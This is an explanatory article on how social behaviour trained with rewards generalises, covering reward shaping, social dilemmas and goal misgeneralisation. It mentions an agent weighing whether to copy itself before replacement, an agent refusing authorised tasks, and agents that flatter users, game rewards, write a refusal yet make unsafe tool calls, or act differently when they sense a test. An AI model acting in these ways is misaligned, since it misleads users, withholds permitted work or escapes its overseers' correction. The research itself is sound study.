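# How social behaviour trained with rewards on scripted scenarios generalises to new situations

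## Scenarios, rewards and what counts as a new situation

The social behaviour of an artificial agent is what it does when its actions affect people or other agents, such as whether it tells a customer the truth, leaves food for its neighbours or refuses a harmful request. Developers usually script many situations, let the agent respond and reward the responses they want, rather than program such behaviour directly. The scripts cover only a small part of what the agent will meet later, so the value of the training depends on generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines generalisation as the successful transfer of knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience.

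### One scenario, step by step

For example, a scripted scenario might use a language model as an online shop's assistant. A customer writes that her kettle has a three-year warranty and asks the assistant to confirm it, but the shop's records, which the assistant can read, list a one-year warranty. A grader (a person, a program or a second language model) gives the assistant's reply 1 point if it corrects the claim and 0 if it confirms it.

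The assistant's observation consists of the customer's message and the records. The assistant's policy is the learned mapping from observations to behaviour. For a language model, this is a probability distribution over replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the probability of reply y given prompt x as π(y | x). The reward, r(x, y), is the grader's score. An episode is one run of the scenario, from first message to score. The training distribution is the full set of scripted scenarios and how often each occurs.

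Designers have two main ways to change the policy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) somebody supplies a good reply, and training raises the probability that the model produces that reply, word by word. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example reply. The model generates its own replies, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring replies become more likely. In a common form of RL for language models, the algorithm maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, π_base. The ideal result is then

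π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where β sets how hard the training pushes and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the shop's model starts out correcting the customer half the time, and β is 2. Training multiplies the weight of correcting replies by e², about 7.4, and leaves the weight of confirming replies as it was, so corrections rise to 88%. If the model starts out correcting one customer in a thousand, the same push gets it only to about seven in a thousand. RL of this kind amplifies what a model already sometimes does.

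Training with rewards amplifies whichever behaviour the grader favours. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak training pressure, sycophancy (their term for endorsing a user's false belief) increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Such gaps were common in their experiments. The choice of training method also seems to matter. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), the reinforcement learning methods reduced sycophancy more than the supervised fine-tuning methods did.

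### A game and a rubric

The same terms apply to agents that never use language. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a video game in which agents gather apples from a shared field. Each agent observes a window of pixels around itself and can move or fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps. Its reward comes only from the apples it collects, and its policy π(a | o) gives the probability of action a on observation o. Apples regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. The game is a social dilemma because each agent gains by harvesting fast, but all do better if all hold back.

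An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably. Groups on a larger map went through three phases. For roughly 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they emptied the field, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered because the agents had learned to shoot one another out of the game, so fewer were picking at any one time. Training with a reward only for apples produced both restraint and aggression.

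For open-ended replies a single right-or-wrong mark is often too coarse, and designers turn to a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge scores one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

in which s is the score on criterion c_k and w_k is its weight. A rubric for the kettle might give three points for stating the one-year term, one for courtesy and one for suggesting what the customer can do next. A charming reply that confirms the false claim would still collect two points out of five. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied checklists of this sort to medicine and science. The training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, and the mean score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training prompts to 0.825 in the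 third before it fell back. A curve like that describes the scenarios in the training set. It leaves open what the model does with a request that nobody wrote a rubric for.

### Four ways for a situation to be new

The mildest test of generalisation uses new scenarios from the same source, such as another customer with another kettle. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers and report that random splits of this kind had been the standard for decades, but that many models scored very well on them and failed elsewhere. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests change something about the scenarios. For social behaviour, four changes matter most.

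A new situation can differ from the training scenarios in topic. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses scripted dialogues to train a detector of sycophancy. In every dialogue, a professor asserts something and asks the assistant what it believes. The assertions come from four areas, including cities, companies and Spanish-English translations. A designer could use such a set to train an assistant on three areas and test it on the fourth.

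A situation can be new because its incentives differ from those in training. In an experiment from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model judges whether a user's answer to a small addition problem is right. If the user is wrong, saying so earns 1 point and agreeing earns s points, where s stands for how suggestible the evaluator is. Training draws s from between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes earns more than correcting it. The experiment keeps values below 0.5 out of training and tests the model with a label for the strictest evaluator, which gives no points for agreeing with a wrong answer.

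A third kind of change is a new partner. An apple-gatherer that learned restraint while alone would gain little from it in a group, because others would pick the apples it left. Perolat and colleagues did not test this transfer, since they trained the lone agent and the groups separately. But their results suggest that the same reward's effect depends strongly on whether other agents are present. For the shop assistant, a new partner would be another firm's purchasing software sending a message instead of a customer.

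The fourth change is in format or role, as when an assistant that used to give advice receives tools and starts to act. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and posed each request both in plain chat and with tools available, such as tools that place trades or change a student's grade. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe. Across five open models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call under ordinary tool prompts. Safety reminders in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) narrowed this gap between chat and tool use in every model but did not close it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote a refusal and also made the prohibited tool call.

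"Out-of-distribution" covers all of this, so the term is of little use unless the kind of shift is named. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the usual statistical categories. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same, which is roughly the case with a new topic. Under concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right response changes. New incentives can have this effect, and a policy that observes no sign of the change cannot adapt to it. Under sub-population shift, only the proportions of different kinds of input change. For example, if every scripted customer is mistaken, an assistant that contradicts everybody gets full reward, but it would usually be wrong in a shop where most customers are right. In the professor dialogues, 29% of the examples that count as candid are honest agreement with a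 true claim, which guards against a similar error in the detector.

Experiments also tend to change more than one thing at a time. Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts name particular tools that the chat prompts never mention, so the wording changed along with the role. Their percentages therefore reflect both changes together.

### Competence and propensity

An agent can go wrong in a new situation because either its competence or its propensities fail to generalise. The shop assistant may confirm a false warranty because it misreads an unfamiliar supplier's records, which is a failure of competence. Or it may read them correctly and agree with the customer anyway, in which case its propensity to correct people has failed to generalise. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains a capability as something a model would usually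 succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to explain how to build a bioweapon and still have no tendency to do so.

A neutral question helps tell the two apart. If the assistant gives the correct warranty length when asked how long the warranty lasts, but agrees with a customer who wrongly says it lasts three years, the fault is in its propensity. Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding from their measure any error that occurs when the prompt contains no stated belief.

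The two also call for different mathematics, according to Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the standard model of a capability, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ the agent's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves:

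P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is an agent that likes red things and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight fondness for red can make the agent choose the wrong pot, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong fondness will. The shop assistant's agreeableness also has to stay within a range, because an assistant that is too agreeable confirms false claims and one that is not agreeable enough disputes true ones.

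Estimates from one benchmark predicted the models' behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. But the team induced the propensities deliberately, so the result supports the measurement method more than any claim about tendencies that reward training produces.

Raw safety scores easily blur the distinction. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools sparingly on harmless requests. In *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. The low completion rate could reflect excessive caution or inability, so the benchmark compares counterfactual versions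 of a task to distinguish the two.

The worry in training social behaviour is that an agent will stay competent in a new situation while its propensity changes. One form of this is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains effective but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### New situations and new scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, stores notes from earlier steps and carries out its output as commands. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object to safety tests that describe a hypothetical situation to a model without a scaffold and ask what it would do. They argue that treating the answers as predictions of behaviour assumes that they carry over to the model's behaviour inside a scaffold (scaffold-generalisation) and that this behaviour carries over across the real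 situations that matter (situation-generalisation). Training relies on the same two assumptions. The shop assistant faces a new situation when it encounters a false claim about a medicine in the same chat window, and has a new scaffold when it encounters the old claim about the kettle but can now issue refunds.

They begin their case against scaffold-generalisation by noting that a scaffold changes a model's inputs, its available outputs, its interaction with an environment and the processing in between. In a questionnaire, a model might read in a few sentences that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. A working agent would have to piece those facts together from a stream of lunch plans, company policies and an email about an upgrade, without being asked the question. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which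 standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They concede that the evidence is preliminary. Training inside a scaffold would only partly help, because outside developers can connect a model to scaffolds that its maker has never seen.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is evidence against a blanket version of this worry. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both bare and inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and drops most of the multiple-choice options in the process, lowered it by 7.3 points. Its effect also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Switching between multiple-choice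 and open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also had different scoring methods. These benchmarks all score answers to questions, whereas Gupta and colleagues scored tool calls. Both results can hold if wrapping a model in software affects its behaviour less than giving it consequential actions to take.

Situation-generalisation is no easier to establish. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that a few tests can show that a car is safe to drive because it will behave much the same on other roads, but that we can't assume this of an agent with a large repertoire of actions. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, adds to the difficulty because the test may then be a special situation for the model.

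Suppose the shop assistant finishes training with a perfect score. It may have learned a narrow rule about warranties, or a convention that works with one kind of customer. It may have become more truthful in general, or learned a principle about when people need correcting, or a habit that appears when a reply looks likely to be graded. In the scripted scenarios, all of these lead to the same replies and the same reward. They lead to different replies when the topic, the incentives, the partner or the role changes, so the assistant's behaviour then depends on which of them it learned.

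## What reward shaping changes and what it leaves open

An agent that gets its score only at the end of a long game or conversation has trouble learning which of its actions earned that score. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Some of these rewards only speed up learning, while others change which behaviour is best, either by accident or because the designer wants the agent to take other agents' rewards into account. A theorem from 1999 separates the two cases, but only for agents that learn the best behaviour in every state.

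### Taking the profit out of a loop

Suppose an agent deals with the same neighbour every day, and its designer wants it to make up after a quarrel. The designer gives it +1 for each apology, but the agent can apologise only after an offence, so it can collect the bonus repeatedly by offending and apologising again and again. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a point one step later counts for 0.9 of a point now, so each round is worth 0.9 at the moment of the offence. Unless an offence reduces the agent's other rewards by more than that, the bonus trains it to be rude. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that carelessly chosen bonuses can reward such cycles, and cite an earlier experiment in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle. In language models, exploiting a grader in this way is a form of reward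 hacking.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. Each move from state s to state s' then earns an extra

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. An optimal policy here is one that earns the highest expected sum of discounted rewards from every state.

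The proof takes a few lines. Along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so shaping changes the return of every course of action by the same amount and does not affect which one is best.

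In the quarrel example, let Φ be 1 while the two are on good terms and 0 after an offence. The shaping reward for offending is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The shaping reward for apologising on the next step is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, which discounting reduces to 0.81, so offending and apologising add −0.19 in total. Two steps of staying on good terms add −0.1 and −0.09, which is also −0.19, so the agent no longer gains extra reward by offending and then apologising.

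The same arithmetic limits what a potential can achieve. Right after an offence, an agent earns 0.9 for apologising and nothing for sulking, which encourages an untrained agent to apologise. But it then loses 0.1 for every step it stays on good terms, and over an endless future these discounted losses cancel the 0.9. If the underlying reward gives the agent no reason to make up, adding the potential does not create one. A designer who wants apologies for their own sake has to reward them directly and accept the risk of a loop of offending and apologising.

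### Conditions of the theorem

The shaping term must use the same discount factor γ as the agent's learning rule, and the potential Φ must be zero wherever an episode ends. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) includes the second requirement in its definition. If an episode stops after T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so without that requirement an agent could gain extra reward by ending in a state with a high potential.

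Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the potentials may change during training as long as the shaping reward uses each state's potential from when the agent was there. They tested this in a maze, giving the agent random potentials that never settled. In one version, the potentials encouraged it to move away from the goal. The agent took longer to learn but still found the shortest route, 41 steps.

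Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that any bonus without the potential form changes the best behaviour in at least one environment. In their example, a direct route and a detour lead to the same place, and the bonus is larger by Δ along the detour. If the true reward is larger by Δ/2 along the direct route, adding the bonus makes the agent take the detour instead. The same bonus may do no harm in other environments, so a designer who knows the environment well can sometimes use such a bonus safely.

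Potential-based shaping has no effect when a language model writes a single reply and gets a score. The potential subtracts the same Φ(x) from the score of every reply to prompt x, and the normalising factor Z(x) cancels it in the formula given earlier for the ideal policy. A rubric's point for courtesy is not this harmless kind of shaping, because it raises the scores of courteous replies relative to curt ones. With enough weight, it would give a courteous but false reply a higher score than a curt but true one.

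### Several agents learning at once

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The shaping terms still telescope, so shaping changes agent i's total reward by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever the agents do. Devlin and Kudenko used this to show that potentials neither create nor remove equilibria, and Lu and colleagues proved both this result and its converse.

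Most games have more than one equilibrium, and potentials can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that, for an agent that keeps a table of estimated action values, adding a fixed potential has the same effect as raising its initial estimates in each state by that state's potential. A single learner in a stable environment eventually corrects bad initial estimates. When several agents are learning, one agent's early choices alter what the others experience, and the group may settle on a different equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes the underlying point in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that other agents can correctly be treated as part of the environment only while their policies are frozen, not while everyone is learning.

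Devlin and Kudenko's experiment uses a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky branch each agent picks action a or b, and the result is 10 points if they match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time. Potentials that rose along the path to a match raised this to 100%. Potentials that rose along the path to a mismatch lowered it to 0%, but the agents took the safe branch rather than learning to mismatch. They did learn to mismatch when the potentials were replaced with plain bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the states on the way to a mismatch.

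In the 2012 version of the game, the safe branch was worth 5, and agents trained without shaping learned to match less than a tenth of the time. Even random potentials made matching more common, because they changed what the agents tried. Garrido-Merchán lists as a known result that noisy learners of this kind select the less risky equilibrium over the one with the higher payoff. A potential can help a designer get agents to the cooperative outcome despite this tendency, provided that outcome is already an equilibrium.

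### Rewards meant to change the game

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does. For example, a player might get 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Since the game ends after one move, shaping with a potential lowers all four payoffs by the same amount. Defecting still gives the higher payoff, so the designer has to change the game to get cooperation.

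The most direct way to shape the reward is to add the partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to the agent's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so cooperating is better if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/4. Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the partner does. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner.

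With w = 1 every agent maximises the group's total, which looks like the natural choice. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, report that naively optimising the group's reward works poorly in larger games because of the lazy agent problem: an agent that gets credit for other agents' work may never learn to contribute. They adapted a model from behavioural economics instead. Among N agents with rewards r₁ to r_N, agent i receives

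Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the β term penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. In games that last many steps, agents earn rewards at different moments, so the comparison uses a running total for each agent that fades over time, eᵗ = γλeᵗ⁻¹ + rᵗ, where λ is a setting that helps control how fast it fades. Each agent can see everybody's running total.

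Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no direct reward. Harvest resembles the apple game described earlier, except that the beam fines its target instead of removing it. Agents with no social term failed in both games. In Cleanup, guilt helped if enough of the group had it, but envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped a little when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent had it, because that agent punished the others for overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to timing. Overharvesting does its damage slowly, but the guilt penalty or the fine follows almost at once, and agents learn more easily from an immediate signal.

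In the Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion has a different effect from weighting the partner's payoff. Exploiting a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5β, so an agent with β above 0.4 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, so the agent still defects against a defector. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, so it is again unclear which one the agents will reach.

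Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes its use in reinforcement learning as changing an agent's reward according to a target split between its own reward and that of others. One can write the split as an angle, θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward), and penalise distance from the target:

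U = r_own − k · |θ_target − θ|

A selfish agent has a target angle of 0°, a prosocial agent 45° and an altruist 90°, and k sets the strength of the penalty for missing the target. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give an angle of 45°, so a prosocial agent is penalised for neither. If k is above about 2.5 (with angles in radians), the agent no longer gains by exploiting a cooperator, but it still does better to defect against a defector. A reward based only on the split would be the same for a fair share of a large total as for a fair share of a small one, so only the agent's own payoff favours the larger total.

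McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different orientations and trained them in two social dilemmas. Agents from mixed populations developed more general and higher-performing policies than agents from uniform ones. This suggests that designers can influence what agents learn through the choice of training partners as well as the reward, but only tests with partners not seen in training can show how far the benefit extends.

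A third kind of reward leaves other agents' payoffs out altogether. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent earns a bonus for actions that change what others do. It considers what it could have done instead, predicts how another agent would have responded, and compares the two. In symbols, the bonus for agent i is

cᵢ = Σⱼ D_KL( p(aⱼ | aᵢ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) )

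where p(aⱼ | s) averages over the actions that agent i might have taken and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If a neighbour goes left with probability 0.9 after the agent's actual move, but with probability 0.5 on average over its possible moves, the bonus is about 0.37. Agents with this bonus reached a higher collective reward than strong baseline agents, which often failed to learn at all. In a second experiment the bonus trained agents to use a communication channel. Nothing in the formula favours helpful influence, however. An agent that scares its neighbour off with a beam also changes the neighbour's behaviour, so the cooperation in these experiments depended on the games as well as on the bonus.

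### Learning a weight or learning an act

Suppose a designer trains an agent on the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.8. Cooperation is dominant, and the agent learns to cooperate every time. It may have learned to choose whichever action has the higher weighted payoff, or simply to cooperate, and its record fits both equally well. Raising the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 5.8 would distinguish the two, because defecting against a cooperator would then have the higher weighted payoff.

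| Agent's act and partner's act | Weighted payoff at w = 0.8, temptation 5 | Weighted payoff at w = 0.8, temptation 5.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Cooperate with a defector | 4.0 | 4.64 |
| Defect against a defector | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The agent that learned the weighted payoff now defects against a cooperator, because defecting gives it 5.8 and cooperating gives 5.4, but it still cooperates with a defector. The agent that learned the act of cooperating keeps cooperating. Mutual cooperation still gives the pair the highest total, 6 against 5.8, so a designer who wanted the best joint outcome would call the defection a failure. The agent is acting in line with its training reward, though, and the fault lies in the weight, which would have to exceed 0.93 to keep cooperation dominant at the new temptation payoff.

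Learning the act is not necessarily safer than learning the weighted payoff. In a new game where the formerly cooperative action harms the partner, an agent that learned the act keeps choosing it, while one that learned the weighted payoff stops. This assumes that the agent can see the payoffs, and a training set in which the temptation payoff is always 5 would not reward it for checking them.

### States that training never reached

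All these results assume that the reward is defined in every state, and they describe the best behaviour under that reward. The theorem about potentials compares two sets of optimal policies, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent has learned an optimal policy. For Q-learning, the standard method that keeps a table of values for states and actions, Devlin and Kudenko give the usual conditions for learning one: the rewards must be bounded, exploration and the learning rate must shrink to zero, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, which it has not done in a new situation.

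The effect of shaping in states the agent never visited depends on how the agent stores what it has learned. In a table, those states keep their starting values. A fixed potential raises these values equally for all actions, so it gives the agent no preference among them. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on familiar states also changes its output in unfamiliar ones. Two networks, one trained with shaping and one without, may both behave optimally in every state they visit, yet they can act differently in a state that neither has seen. The theorem still holds, because the best action in that state is the same under both rewards, but neither network has learned which action that is.

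Suppose the quarrelling agent's underlying reward penalises bad relations, so the best policy is to avoid offence and to apologise immediately after any offence that still happens. As the agent improves, it offends less often, so almost all of its later experience comes from days on good terms and it gets little practice at apologising. When it meets a new neighbour who takes offence at something harmless, its response depends on what it retains from early training and on how the network generalises. The designer could give it more practice by starting some episodes just after an offence. This leaves the reward unchanged but alters the training distribution, which the theorem does not restrict.

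### How far behaviour identifies a reward

Reward shaping makes it harder to infer from an agent's behaviour what it has learned. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain the behaviour, but if adding a potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged, nobody can tell from that behaviour whether the potential was there. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) describes this ambiguity as an effect of reward shaping and notes that resolving it requires prior knowledge of the environment.

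*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how ambiguous the reward remains under several sources of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Even with unlimited data, several rewards often fit equally well, so the reward is only partially identifiable. Potentials account for part of this ambiguity. The paper also extends the 1999 theorem by describing every change to a reward that leaves its optimal policies the same.

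They also explain that the ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. An observer who sees an agent always cooperate at a temptation of 5 can conclude only that w is above 2/3 or that the agent gets a reward for cooperating itself. That is enough to predict more games with the same payoffs, but not games with a temptation of 5.8. Watching a second game narrows the possibilities. If the agent defects against a cooperator at 5.8, either a w between 0.67 and 0.93 or a fixed reward for cooperating worth between 2 and 2.8 points would explain both games on its own. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same benefit from combining behaviour across several tasks. The method assumes that the agent is maximising some reward, but a network that has learned a set of habits may not match any simple reward.

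For language models, the ambiguity can arise in the reward itself, before the policy is trained. Developers often ask people which of two replies is better and fit a reward to their answers. If every customer in the comparisons is wrong about the warranty, a reward for telling the truth and a reward for contradicting the customer rank every pair the same way. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not distinguish the two, so the fitted reward may still favour an assistant that contradicts everybody.

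## Why several learned rules fit the same training scenarios

Several rules can earn the same reward in training, even when the reward is right in every scenario. For example, if every scripted customer is wrong, an agent that contradicts everybody scores the same as one that checks the records. An agent may therefore learn the unintended rule and follow it competently in new situations where it does harm.

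### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation for agents trained with RL. The agent is trained on a reward R, the intended objective. When some aspect of the environment then changes, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise a different reward R′, its behavioural objective.

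To tell this apart from mere floundering, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function. The other treats it as the output of a device, which is a fixed set of reactions without a goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function R or device d. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. On a small grid, the behaviour of a simulated agent that walked straight to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where lower means more probable. For a simulated agent that could follow only one route and moved at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, slightly favouring the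 device explanation. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that goal's task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

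Goal misgeneralisation differs from what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, where the reward itself favours the bad behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the training grader would give the agent's new behaviour a low score. If the shop's grader would give a point for confirming a false warranty, the reward is wrong. If it would give no point, and the assistant can read the records, the assistant has learned the wrong goal.

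With real systems it is often hard to tell which failure has occurred. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that learned from human preferences, gave detailed tips on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training consisted mostly of innocuous questions, for which "give an informative answer" was a good rule. But the people comparing replies during training were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one. One of the model's developers guessed that they had been split over such answers. Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

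### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but could be anywhere in the test levels. In those levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, even though training had correctly rewarded them only for reaching the coin.

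The team then placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels. Even a 2% share made agents far more likely to go for the coin at test time, and larger shares helped further. An agent that only runs right often misses a randomly placed coin, so the two rules no longer earn the same reward in those levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Their agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level, including in positions not used in training.

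A little variety was less effective in a maze game, so the 2% figure is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a piece of cheese, which they placed at random within a region around the maze's top right corner. They made the region larger from one experiment to the next. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide at much smaller sizes.

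It is also not obvious which wrong rule an agent has learned. "Run right" and "run to the wall" both describe the CoinRun agents, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going, which fits "run right". But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

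There is some evidence that an agent can correct its goal without further rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) went for the coin after it continued learning in the test levels without reward information.

### A partner who leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues found a social version of the same failure in an agent that was not designed to show it. The agent moves through a 3D world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere, loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and can observe the rewards it has received so far. During training, an expert bot was often present and visited the spheres in the right order, but it sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and continue alone.

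At test time the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have noticed the penalties and started to explore, but in training the partner had always been right, so the agent had never gained anything by leaving it. The researchers also tested a loss of competence by turning the agent's view upside down. The agent then got stuck near the top of the map, which earns roughly nothing, whereas competently following the anti-expert earns a large negative score.

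Similar behaviour can arise without RL. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a user wants the value of an expression such as j + o − 6. Each dialogue contains questions about the two unknown numbers, followed by the answer, so every example fitted the rule "ask at least one question first". With one or three unknowns, Gopher generated the right questions. For 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it generated "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

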